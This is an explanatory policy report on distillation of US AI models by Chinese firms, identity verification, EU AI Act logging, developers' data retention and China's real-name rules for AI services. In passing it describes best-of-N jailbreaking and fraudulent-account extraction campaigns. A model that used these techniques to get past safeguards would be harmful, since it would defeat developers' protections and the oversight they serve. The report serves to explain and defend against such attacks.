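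One of Anthropic's responses was to tighten verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because fraudsters had abused those routes most. The reason is sensible, but the extra scrutiny falls on small and new customers, who have the shortest track records.

OpenAI made similar accusations early in 2026. In April Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, said such campaigns let foreign companies release models that seem to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June Anthropic told Congress that the Chinese technology group Alibaba had used tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts for more than 28 million exchanges. That is considerably more than the three earlier campaigns combined.

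### The agencies' advisory of September 2026

On 8 September the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI backed the companies. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI in addition to Anthropic's original three. The agencies say the Chinese companies have extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of text that models process) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, and call distillation the core of those companies' development strategy.

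The advisory is more detailed than Anthropic's post but contains at least one mistake. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before either model was on sale. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies also offer no direct evidence for their statement that the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Neither point refutes the main accusation, which partly matches what Anthropic had reported months earlier. It is unclear how much the agencies relied on the companies' own reports.

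The agencies' more detailed recommendations include stronger verification of account holders and closer monitoring of single subscriptions that use as much as a whole company would, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. Identity checks are not among the three actions the agencies want immediately, which are detecting suspicious prompts and accounts, altering answers for suspected distillers, and sharing intelligence between model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers.

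Altering answers could hurt innocent customers more than a refusal does. The agencies suggest that developers give suspects shallower answers, or switch them to a weaker model, without telling them. SecureWorld notes that a developer could easily mistake a heavy legitimate user for a distiller. The invoice firm in Leeds would notice a failed identity check and could try to contest it. If its answers quietly got worse, it would probably blame the model and wouldn't know there was a decision to appeal.

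The agencies' list of indicators to share includes internet addresses, domains, query volumes and timing patterns, but not passports or customer names, so developers could follow the advice without exchanging identity records. Anthropic already shares technical indicators with other developers, cloud providers and the authorities. SecureWorld objects that the agencies have not explained who would run a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have. This is a serious gap because sharing information between competitors can raise antitrust problems, as Egan and Heim had pointed out for cloud providers three years earlier. Query volumes are also commercially sensitive, since they show how much a customer is buying.

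### Who owns the customer

A real company with valid papers may still belong to a group that the developer wants to exclude. Anthropic's terms already excluded customers in China, and on 4 September 2025 it also barred companies that are more than 50% owned from unsupported regions, wherever they operate (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). Anthropic argued that Chinese groups could use foreign subsidiaries to get its technology and advance military uses, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) described the ban as a first for an American AI company.

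The 50% ownership threshold is simple and fairly generous. A Singaporean start-up in which one Chinese investor holds 40% would have to name that investor under the US Treasury's 25% definition of a beneficial owner, but it could still buy from Anthropic. Checking even the 50% threshold takes more information than the help page requires, because a registration number leads to a public register, and many registers do not show who ultimately owns a company.

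OpenAI and Google set different limits. In July 2026 both confirmed to the Financial Times that they had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three parent groups as having alleged links to the Chinese military, and Alibaba is contesting its listing in court. The sales were lawful because US controls did not generally stop these companies from using American models through subsidiaries abroad. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, treated this as a gap in the export controls. The November rule on rented chips may since have narrowed the gap, at least for models that run in foreign data centres.

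OpenAI blocks direct access from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can monitor them. "We don't think nationality alone should decide access," it said, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*. This position has some merit, because a subsidiary that signs up under its own name gives the developer an identity to attach to its usage logs and a contract to end. In June, OpenAI cut off Alibaba-linked users of its API after it suspected distillation, and reported them to the US government, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Google Confirm AI Model Sales To Singapore Units*. But the users had access until then, and OpenAI has not disclosed how much they had extracted.

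Anthropic's stricter policy did not keep Alibaba out either, if the figures the company gave Congress are right. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026), a Ukrainian account of the same investigation, reports that Anthropic conceded in July that the ownership ban is hard to enforce and had just begun to close off ways around it. The ban has probably stopped the Chinese-owned companies that obey the terms they sign, including many ordinary businesses with no interest in training a model.

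### What the checks have stopped so far

OpenAI's check keeps unverified organisations away from the products it guards, as the forum users discovered, but it is much harder to establish whether it keeps out the organisations it should. In every distillation case that Anthropic has described in detail, the decisive evidence came from request data, traffic patterns and information from other companies. Anthropic does not mention an identity document exposing a distiller in any of those accounts.

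Some extraction also took place after Anthropic had introduced identity checks. The agencies report that Moonshot extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5, which first went on sale in June 2026. More than three months earlier, Anthropic had announced tighter verification for the accounts that fraudsters abused most, and two months earlier it had begun asking some users for identity documents. Z.AI had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by the middle of the year. The agencies do not break these totals down by route, so some of the traffic may have come through cloud platforms or resellers, where users may never have faced the developer's own check.

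The campaigns might still have been larger without the checks. If every account had needed its own verified person, the 24,000 accounts of February would have required documents from 24,000 people, which is a real obstacle. But Anthropic checks only a small share of its users, so most accounts would never have faced that obstacle. The 28 million exchanges it reported in June don't prove that the checks failed, because they concern a different company and Anthropic may have become better at finding such exchanges.

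The number of honest customers who have left because of the checks is also unknown. Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification* predicts that some will move to developers that don't ask for identification, or run open-weight models on their own machines. OpenAI and Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing how many customers they checked, how many failed, how many of those later passed, and how many accounts they banned after verifying them.

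## Usage logs under the EU AI Act and in developers' own terms

Anthropic uncovered the distillation campaigns mainly by studying requests, which it could do only because it had kept records of them. How long such records last depends on the European Union's AI Act, which will require companies to log the use of certain sensitive systems, and on the retention periods that developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic set in their customer terms. For most prompts only the developer's terms apply, because the Act's logging duties cover a fairly narrow class of products.

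### What the Act requires of high-risk systems

Most of the Act's duties apply only to AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, explain that a system can qualify in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. Or its maker can intend it for use in one of the eight fields in Annex III, which include the administration of justice and access to education. An AI agent that books travel would normally fall outside both groups.

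According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people spot dangerous situations and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it in use. Article 12 sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces on camera against a database. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who verified the result. Even for these systems, the Act does not require logs to record a customer's identity, because the people who verify matches work for the operator.

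Suppose a private university in Lyon ranks applicants with software from a small vendor, and the software sends each application to a large model through an API. The Act calls the vendor the provider and the university the deployer. Article 19 requires the vendor to keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months, and the European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for the university. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so if rejected applicants have a year to appeal, six months may be too short. Data-protection law can change the period, and banks keep their logs under the rules for financial records.

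Deployers must keep only the logs "under their control", so if the logs exist only on the vendor's servers, the university has nothing to keep, although it must still monitor the system and report serious incidents. Flux Point Studios, a software vendor, warns in its guide to Article 12 that a system often outlasts the contract for it, so a customer that relies on its supplier's logs may lose them when it changes supplier. The university would do better to negotiate a contractual right to copy the logs.

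Firms also have to be able to find the records. According to IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, most mid-sized companies have retention policies, but they often cannot prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

### The new dates

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for systems in the fields listed in Annex III, but an amending regulation, published that summer on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for those systems and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products and their safety components. The *Article 12* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives the same dates for logging.

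A system already on the market by the relevant date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An admissions product that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore avoid the logging duty for years, while a rival launched in January 2028 must comply from launch. This favours existing products over new ones, whether a large company or a small one makes them. The advantage may not last long, since software makers often redesign their products.

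The amendment also lets all small and medium-sized firms use a simplified quality-management procedure that the Act had offered only to the smallest, but the simplification does not cover logs.

### Makers of general-purpose models

The model that the Lyon vendor uses comes under separate rules for general-purpose models. Article 53 sets duties for all makers of such models, and Article 55 adds more for those whose models pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and Ansari points out that crossing this threshold creates no duty tied to individual uses of the finished model.

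In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply with the Act. According to the Commission, the chapters on transparency and copyright are for every maker of a general-purpose model and include a form for documenting the model. A third chapter, on safety and security, applies only to the few developers with the most advanced models. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act itself contains little on malicious misuse, while the Code includes extensive measures against it.

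A developer that has signed the Code might decide to log requests or vet users as part of those measures. Neither the Act nor the Code requires it to identify each customer, whereas China requires real names as well as logs. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information from developers and access to their models. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

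### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep

Both companies normally delete the content of API requests within a month. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results, for up to 30 days. Anthropic sets the same limit for API inputs and outputs in *How long do you store my organization’s data?* The Lyon vendor therefore cannot rely on the developer's log to satisfy the Act, because the developer would delete it about five months too early.

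Some customers, such as hospitals and banks, want the developer to keep nothing. Both companies offer "zero data retention", under which they do not store prompts or answers after processing a request. The agreement covers only content, so OpenAI still collects account details and usage statistics. An investigator could learn from these that an account was busy on a certain night, but not what its user asked.

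| Kind of request | OpenAI's API | Anthropic's API |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Up to 30 days | Up to 30 days |
| Customer with zero retention | No content, with OpenAI's prior approval | No content, by agreement |
| Suspected abuse | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm | Longer if needed to enforce its usage policy |
| Strongest models | OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from particular customers, with written notice | At least 30 days by default, with temporary exceptions |

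OpenAI keeps images for manual review if its classifier flags them as possible child sexual abuse material, even for zero-retention customers. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic kept flagged prompts from its consumer and trial services for up to two years, and kept the scores its safety classifiers gave to requests for seven years.

Data retention, covered in the last row of the table, became a point of competition in 2026. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it ended zero retention for them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now lists six models, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, under the same rule on every platform that sells them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* justifies the change by citing attacks that nobody can recognise from a single request. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for instance, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden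 prompt, hoping one gets past the safeguards. Approved reviewers can read a stored conversation in limited cases, such as when a classifier flags it, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

OpenAI answered in August with *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). It accepted that some dangers appear only across many requests, but proposed "Private Safety Processing", which keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys only the customer holds. Automated systems look for patterns and send OpenAI the type and severity of a problem, but not the text. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic's 30-day rule.

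OpenAI, however, reserves the right to withdraw zero retention from specific customers for particular models. Under one fallback, it stores their content in encrypted logs that its staff cannot review unless the law requires it. Under another, for investigating or preventing severe risks, staff can read content that classifiers have flagged.

Anthropic announced something similar in September, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, where Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of traffic and send warnings to the customer's staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero retention for their internal applications. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including the largest US banks, which have security teams to investigate warnings.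 Sending warnings to the customer works well when someone has stolen a bank employee's login, but it would work badly if the customer itself were misusing the model. A developer that can read less of its customers' traffic therefore depends more on having vetted them properly.

### Who holds the log when a cloud sells the model

Bedrock is Amazon's service for renting out models, including those of other developers. Before June 2026, customers' prompts stayed inside Amazon's systems, so the other developers never saw them, according to InfoQ (2026), and companies' lawyers and security teams had approved Bedrock partly on that basis. To use Fable 5, customers had to turn on a mode that let Amazon share their prompts and outputs with Anthropic, which kept them for 30 days and could have people review them.

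Amazon now keeps the records for Fable 5.1 itself, and its own staff carry out the safety reviews without sharing the data with Anthropic, according to HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of Amazon's announcement. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, but only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models. AWS's *Data retention* explains that Bedrock blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer has set it to keep nothing.

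Google likewise holds the records of Claude use on its own platform. But Amazon also resells Anthropic's service as Claude Platform on AWS, and Anthropic holds those records. Someone investigating a single prompt would first have to find out which product the customer had bought. Finding a distiller would be harder, because a group that spread its accounts over three routes would leave part of its traffic in each log.

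These arrangements matter for the rival-information test because a software firm that uses Fable through Bedrock may compete with one of Amazon's products. Amazon always processed such a firm's prompts, but it now stores them for a month and lets its human reviewers read some of them.

### What one record contains

The usual system log records inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that this is too little for high-risk uses, because many failures happen between people and the software, for example when nobody is sure who was supposed to check a result. A record from the admissions software in Lyon might look like this, with invented values.

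| Field | Entry | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | 48,213 | Exposes a missing record |
| Start and end | 3 March 2028, 09:14:07 to 09:14:11 UTC | Places the event in time |
| Customer account | U-0172 | Leads to the identity record |
| Operator | Staff-31 | Identifies who ran the check |
| Software and model | Ranker 4.2, model version of 10 January 2028 | Helps to trace a change in results to an update |
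| Input | Fingerprint 5d0c…, with the application stored separately | Proves which text the model received |
| Output | Score 41 out of 100 | Shows what the software advised |
| Tool calls | One search of the school-grades database | Shows what else the software consulted |
| Flag | None | Shows errors and safety warnings |
| Human review | Pending, with a later record to cite 48,213 | Shows whether a person made the decision |
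| Previous hash | 7b2f… | Links this record to number 48,212 |
| Own hash | e09a… | Seals everything above |

Such a log can serve all three purposes of Article 12. appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, suggests using logged requests to find the inputs that caused bad behaviour, notice when results drift over time, and monitor daily operation.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

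A hash function turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, while changing a single character gives a completely different one. In a hash chain, the software computes each record's hash from the record's contents together with the previous record's hash:

hₙ = H(recordₙ + hₙ₋₁)

Suppose an applicant complains, and someone at the vendor changes the score in record 48,213 from 41 to 71. The hash of the altered record is no longer e09a…, but record 48,214 still contains e09a… as its "previous hash". An auditor who recomputes the chain will find the mismatch. To hide the change, the person would also have to replace the "previous hash" in record 48,214 and every record after it.

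An ordinary computer can recompute the hashes for a million records in seconds, so the chain gives little protection if the forger controls every copy. The vendor should send the latest hash to the university each evening. If anyone later changed that day's records or earlier ones, the final hash would no longer match the university's copy. The same method would help where customers keep their own logs, as in the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic are building. A customer could send the developer one hash a day without revealing any content.

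The sample record includes only a fingerprint (a hash) of the application, so the vendor can delete the application without breaking the chain. If the record included the prompt itself, deleting the prompt would break every later link. The vendor should mix a random number into the fingerprint and delete that number too, or someone could guess short texts and test whether their fingerprints match.

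A hash chain cannot prove that a record was true when the software wrote it. Attested logging, which is still at the research stage, is meant to address this by using processors that can run a program in a sealed-off area and sign a statement of exactly which code they ran. *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) describes a prototype, built on Intel and Nvidia chips, for testing AI agents before release. The prototype turns the user's prompt into a list of permitted actions, blocks any attempted action that is not on the list, and records each attempted action and its verdict in a hash chain. Several regulators can check the signed evidence independently without seeing the model's weights.

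Signing added less than 1% computing overhead. Regulators still have to trust the chipmakers, and the design does not cover an attacker who can physically tamper with the machine. The design also uses a language model to judge whether an action complies with privacy law, so an unaltered record could still contain a wrong judgment.

### What logs cost

Storage is the cheapest part. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a month and stores 10 kilobytes for each, or about 1,700 words of English. That adds 10 terabytes a month, so if the service deletes records after six months, it eventually holds 60 terabytes. At an assumed price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte per month, storing them costs $1,380 a month, compared with $230 for keeping only 30 days of records.

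Agents can generate far more log data, because their software often resends the whole history of a task with each request. If the average record were 400 kilobytes, about the length of a novel, the six-month log would cost about $55,000 a month, which is still small for a service of that size. A vendor handling a million monthly requests, at 10 kilobytes each, would pay $1.38 a month. Storage costs grow roughly in step with use, so on the cost test they give large firms little advantage.

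Cloud companies also charge for writing data, reading it back and moving it out. Anthropic does not charge for its new safeguards, but customers who keep the logs in their own cloud accounts will pay their providers these fees. Pattern detection adds to the bill because the software has to read the records repeatedly.

Human review costs much more than storage. If classifiers flag one request in 100,000 and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, a billion requests a month would produce 10,000 flags and nearly 1,700 hours of work. The US Commerce Department estimated in 2024 that a 20-minute customer check would cost $39. At that rate, the reviews would cost $195,000 a month, about 140 times the storage bill. Classifiers that raised fewer false alarms without missing more real cases would reduce this cost.

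Security and legal work are closer to a fixed cost. A firm that stores applicants' essays has to control who can open them, log each access and prepare for a breach, whether it has 100 customers or 100,000. It also needs someone who can find a record when an authority asks. Under the amended Act, bodies that protect fundamental rights can obtain documents through the market regulator, which may request them from the provider or deployer. Where the EU's AI Office is the supervisor, mainly for systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, it can impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company fails to answer a formal request. The small vendor in Lyon will probably find this work harder to staff than a hyperscaler would, even though its storage costs almost nothing.

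### Investigations and privacy

A month of records lets a developer detect attacks spread over many requests and notice when a company's account starts being used as if by someone else. Records can also clear an innocent customer. A heavy user whom a developer mistakes for a distiller could point to months of ordinary coding work, if the records had been kept.

Thirty days is short for many investigations. If a hospital discovers a break-in after ten weeks, the developer will have deleted the intruder's prompts unless a classifier flagged them or an investigation had begun. Six months would be better, but the EU's six-month rule doesn't cover the intruder's chatbot account. It applies to systems such as the admissions software, where the usual worry is an unfair decision.

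Longer retention also creates risks. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that collecting companies' descriptions of their security work in one place would create a "honeypot" for hackers by revealing which firms had unpatched weaknesses. Cato also expects researchers and journalists to stop asking how attacks work if they know the government may review their questions. It predicts that regulators will push retention towards the five years that US law requires of banks.

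The honeypot argument is strong, but it also applies to developers' current practice, because they already keep most API requests for 30 days by choice. A legal duty would mainly lengthen that period, and might give a government access to the logs. At a constant rate of use, a six-month log would give a thief about six times as much data as a 30-day log. Leaving the content with each customer would spread the risk over many places, some of them less secure than the developer's own servers. The prediction about five years is more speculative. In 2026 business customers pushed in the opposite direction, and both OpenAI and Anthropic responded by offering to hold less data.

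Ansari considers privacy a more serious problem for monitoring individual requests than for monitoring training runs, and finds that the law on it lags behind the technology. A prompt may reveal a person's illness or debts, which an identity check then links to a name, whereas a training run reveals a company's plans.

Developers could reduce the conflict by keeping different fields for different periods, for example deleting prompts after 30 days but keeping times, account numbers and hashes for longer. Under its 2024 terms, Anthropic partly did this, keeping classifier scores for years after deleting the text. But a novelist who once asked about poisons could still have a high risk score seven years later, and nobody could look up the question to see that it was harmless.

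## China's real-name rule for AI services

Since January 2023, companies that offer AI-generated text, images or sound to the public in China have had to verify who their users are. They must also keep network logs for at least six months and help the police with investigations. The identity check is cheap because phone companies and state agencies have already identified the users. A new provider will probably find it harder to get permission to launch and to control what its service produces than to check identities.

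### Which users have to identify themselves

China's real-name rule for AI services comes from the central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022). The legal definition of "deep synthesis" covers essay writing and question-and-answer dialogue as well as faked faces and voices, so it includes chatbots. Article 9 requires providers to verify users' real identities and forbids them to offer "information publication services" to anyone they have not verified.

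The ban on service covers only publishing, so it is narrower than the duty to verify. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe, for example, publishes nothing. The Chinese central government's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) would have removed the doubt about such users by requiring real identity information from users of generative AI generally. The final text, *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has no such clause. It requires providers to sign agreements with users who register and forbids providers to collect unnecessary personal information.

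The 2022 provisions still apply alongside the later measures. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists real-identity verification among providers' continuing duties. A cautious provider would therefore verify everyone who opens an account, although the text may leave some room for anonymous private chat. The 2023 measures do not apply to AI that a company or university uses internally without offering it to the public.

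The 2022 provisions require the company that offers the service to verify its users' identities. If a start-up builds an app on another firm's model, the start-up checks its own users, and the model's developer may only need to identify the start-up. The June 2026 order against Anthropic, by contrast, made the developer responsible for people even when several contracts separated them from it.

### How a small provider runs the check

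The 2022 provisions name four ways to verify a user.

| Method | Who identified the user earlier | What the provider receives |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile number | The phone company, when it opened the line | A number that the user controls |
| Identity card number | The police, when they issued the card | A number to match against state records |
| Unified social credit code | The business registry | The registration code of a company |
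| National network identity service | The police, through a state platform | Confirmation that the user is a real, identified person |

The mobile number can identify a user because Article 26 of the *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, 2025) forbids phone companies to connect a customer who does not give true identity information. An AI provider can therefore text a code to the user's phone for the user to type in. The provider learns only the number, but the police can get the subscriber's name from the phone company.

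For a five-person start-up in Chengdu with an app that drafts business letters, verifying 10,000 users by text message would cost 500 yuan (about $74), assuming a price of 0.05 yuan per message. In 2024 the US Commerce Department estimated that each check would cost cloud companies $39, or $390,000 for 10,000 users. The comparison is uneven because the American draft rule required much more information. But the start-up would also avoid most of the set-up expenses that small American hosts feared.

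The check is cheap partly because phone companies paid to identify their subscribers and the state paid to issue the identity cards. But a code proves only that somebody holds the phone. A parent may lend a phone to a child, and a fraudster may buy someone else's number. For business customers, a registration code shows that a company exists but not whether the person typing the code works there.

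The fourth method became more important on 15 July 2025, when rules for a national network identity service took effect. *China Introduces National Cyber ID Amid Privacy Concerns* (Lemos, 2025) explains that a citizen registers once with government documents and receives a "network number" or credential to use on other sites. A platform that accepts it must not ask the user for separate identity details, unless another law requires them or the user consents. Under the older method, each website collected the identity information, then had to encrypt it and send it to the state for checking. A small firm that no longer holds this information would expose less data in a breach.

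Caixin Global's *New Rules Issued for Online Identity Verification* (2025) noted that the network ID service is voluntary for citizens. Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme* reported that just over six million people had activated a network ID by May 2025, and Lemos reported 67 participating sites and apps that July. A provider that accepted only network IDs would have turned away nearly everyone, so phone numbers remained the practical way for a new provider to verify users.

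### Logs and labels

Article 23 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to log network operations and security incidents and to keep the logs for at least six months. The European Union sets the same minimum for high-risk AI systems, but the Chinese duty also covers an ordinary letter-writing app. The Chinese law does not specify whether these logs must include users' prompts. The 2022 provisions separately require providers to review prompts and outputs, keep related logs, and store records of any illegal content they find.

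The 2023 measures limit this record-keeping somewhat by forbidding providers to "illegally retain" prompts and usage records that reveal who a user is. Records that another law requires are presumably legal, so the limit mainly affects what a provider keeps for its own purposes.

Since 1 September 2025, the Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have also required providers to label what their services generate. One label is visible to the reader, and another, in the file's metadata, includes the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. If a user asks for content without the visible label, the provider may supply it after explaining the user's responsibilities, but must keep the relevant logs for at least six months. If someone used such an image to spread a false rumour, the police could read the provider's code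 from the file, ask the provider which account made the image, and ask the phone company who owns the account's phone number. This wouldn't work if someone had stripped the metadata, which is easy to do, though the measures forbid it.

Regulators considered cost when designing some of these duties. According to Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main internet regulator, let platforms use simple metadata instead of complex digital watermarks and did not require them to detect every AI-generated file. This is the regulator's own account, but the measures support it, since they encourage watermarks without requiring them.

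### Filing, registration and content control

A start-up that can identify its users still may not be allowed to launch, because the 2023 measures also require a security assessment and an algorithm filing from any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. According to Sabio's *What is China's AIGC Filing?* (2026), a company that trains, fine-tunes or hosts its own model needs a full filing with the CAC, while one whose app calls an already filed model can register with its local regulator instead.

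The lighter route normally avoids a review of how the developer trained the model, but the app's provider still needs its own content moderation, privacy and labelling measures, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* (Sabio, 2026). Sabio writes for a company that helps foreign firms enter the Chinese market, so the company has some interest in presenting the process as demanding. Apps must also display the name and filing number of the model they use, according to *中国、611種類の生成AIサービスが届出を完了* (People's Daily Online, 2025).

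These routes have not kept newcomers out altogether. Completed filings rose from 611 on 1 November 2025 to 1,245 on 31 October 2026, and registered apps and functions reached 955, according to Global Times' *Chinese police find AI training data problems at over 60% of firms*. Registrations grew by 60% from 598 at the end of June, while filings grew by 26% over the same four months. ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) notes that the figures do not equal the number of models or companies, because one company may have several entries.

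The counts also don't show how users are divided among services. The Straits Times' *Users of generative AI in China surges by over 100 million* put the number of users above 700 million in June 2026, with 10,740 companies working on large models, AI agents, robotics and related fields, but these totals don't show the division either. A market with a thousand approved services could still have two or three that almost everyone uses, so a long register doesn't rule out the possibility that the rules entrench incumbents.

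The lighter route is growing faster, which suggests that many newcomers prefer to rent an approved model. They avoid a full filing but become customers of a developer that has completed one. With so many filed services, a start-up can probably switch suppliers, so no single developer gains much power over it. A start-up that wants to fine-tune its own model cannot use the lighter route, which is a larger disadvantage for a firm trying to compete with the developers.

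Even Apple had to adapt its product, training a model specifically for China with Alibaba's support. It received approval for its AI service on iPhones in July 2026, and Shanghai's regulator announced registration for tablets and laptops in November, according to *Apple Intelligence AI service registers with Chinese regulator* (2026). A small foreign firm would be unlikely to have the money or the partner to do the same.

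Failing to register is also harder to hide than a careless identity check, because app stores must verify a service's filing before listing it. Penalties in 2025 were mainly for content-safety, filing and registration violations, according to *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, Mondaq's Chinese-language review of the year. In 2026 the police found problems with training data at more than 60% of the companies they inspected, and they found more than 200 AI services that had not implemented the required network-security scheme. They also observed that most operators concentrated their security resources on preventing inappropriate answers. Global Times' report of the inspections does not mention skipped identity checks, which may mean that companies find the check easy or that the police were looking at other things.

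A company that keeps serving unidentified users after a warning faces a fine of up to 500,000 yuan (about $74,000) under the Cybersecurity Law, while one that fails to stop prohibited content faces up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) if the consequences are exceptionally severe. In serious cases of either kind, regulators can also close the app or revoke the company's licence. Fines and inspection findings do not measure what a firm spends on compliance, but they suggest that content control and registration burden a newcomer more than the identity check does.

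### The rules added and proposed in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. It affirms state support for AI and raises fines for neglecting cybersecurity duties, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). On 15 July, new rules began to apply to AI companions, which simulate a personality and form a continuing emotional relationship with the user. According to Latham & Watkins, companion providers must collect the user's age and the contact details of a guardian or emergency contact. A start-up offering companions therefore has to do more than verify a phone number by text, since that doesn't establish the user's age or supply those contact details.

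Companion services also need a safety assessment before launch, whatever their size, and another when they reach one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. A newcomer therefore has to complete the first assessment before it has earned anything. Customer service and work assistants are exempt, so the letter-writing start-up in Chengdu would need neither.

The Ministry of Public Security has proposed stricter identity checks across the internet. Its draft cybercrime law of 31 January would require platforms to verify users again when an account behaves abnormally, or in places and periods with high crime, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026). This suggests officials think one check at sign-up is not enough. In June, NPC Observer's *Cybercrime Prevention and Control Law of the People's Republic of China* still listed the bill as not enacted. GigaLaw's *China Releases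 Draft Law Targeting Cyberbullying, AI-Enabled Abuse* reports another draft that would require platforms to verify users before letting them post or send messages.

### What the state can learn

The identity check costs little, but it lets the state learn a lot about users. When a person logs in through the national service, the state platform can see which site requested confirmation and when. The state does not need to see the prompts there, because the provider has its own records and Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires it to assist the police and security agencies. The same law forbids cyberspace regulators to use information they obtain in this work for other purposes, but the police can still request it for criminal and national-security investigations.

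Supporters of the service argue that it improves privacy. Lin Wei, the president of a law university in Chongqing, claimed that the 67 participating sites and apps collected 89% less personal information. The Ministry of Public Security, which helped create the service, reportedly published Lin's article. Companies may well hold that much less data, but Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told Lemos that the system was "just switching the holder of data".

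CHRD, a network of Chinese human rights activists, and ARTICLE 19 warned in *China's Draft Internet ID Measure Threatens to Tighten Online Censorship* (2025) that the measure would further restrict free expression and obstruct human rights defenders. Shane Yi, a CHRD researcher, told Lemos that a person banned from one platform can use another, but someone whose state credential the authorities revoke could lose access everywhere. That danger depends on how many services come to require the credential, and in 2025 few accepted it. Similarly, Human Rights Watch reports that under the draft cybercrime law, the police could bar blacklisted people from obtaining a SIM card. Someone without a phone number would lose the easiest way to verify an account with an AI service.

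### Public identity systems in other countries

Other governments could also give small AI firms a ready-made identity check. Malaysia's public digital ID had almost 10 million accounts in February 2026, when its operator signed an agreement with banks, e-wallets and financial technology firms, according to The Star's *MyDigital ID targets 17 million registered accounts by end-2026* (2026). In Italy, 12.4 million people used their electronic identity card to log in to a service in the year to June 2026, and 18,800 public and private services accepted it, according to the Italian Ministry of the Interior's *EIC in figures* (2026). A small Italian AI company could in principle accept the card too, without collecting scans of identity documents or adopting China's rules on content or registration.

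The text-message check is harder to copy, because a code sent to a phone does not identify the user in a country where people can buy prepaid phones without showing identification. Public identity systems also work best for a country's own residents, whereas the American rules on cloud services, rented chips and Anthropic's models were mostly about foreigners. An Italian identity card could help an American developer only if the developer could connect to the Italian system, and accepting a Chinese credential would mean trusting the government whose companies the developer wanted to exclude. None of these systems shows who ultimately owns a company.

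China applies the same basic identity check to a user who wants a poem and one who wants help breaking into a network, because the aim is to make online activity traceable. A government worried only about dangerous abilities could limit the check to the models or functions that have them and leave most users anonymous.

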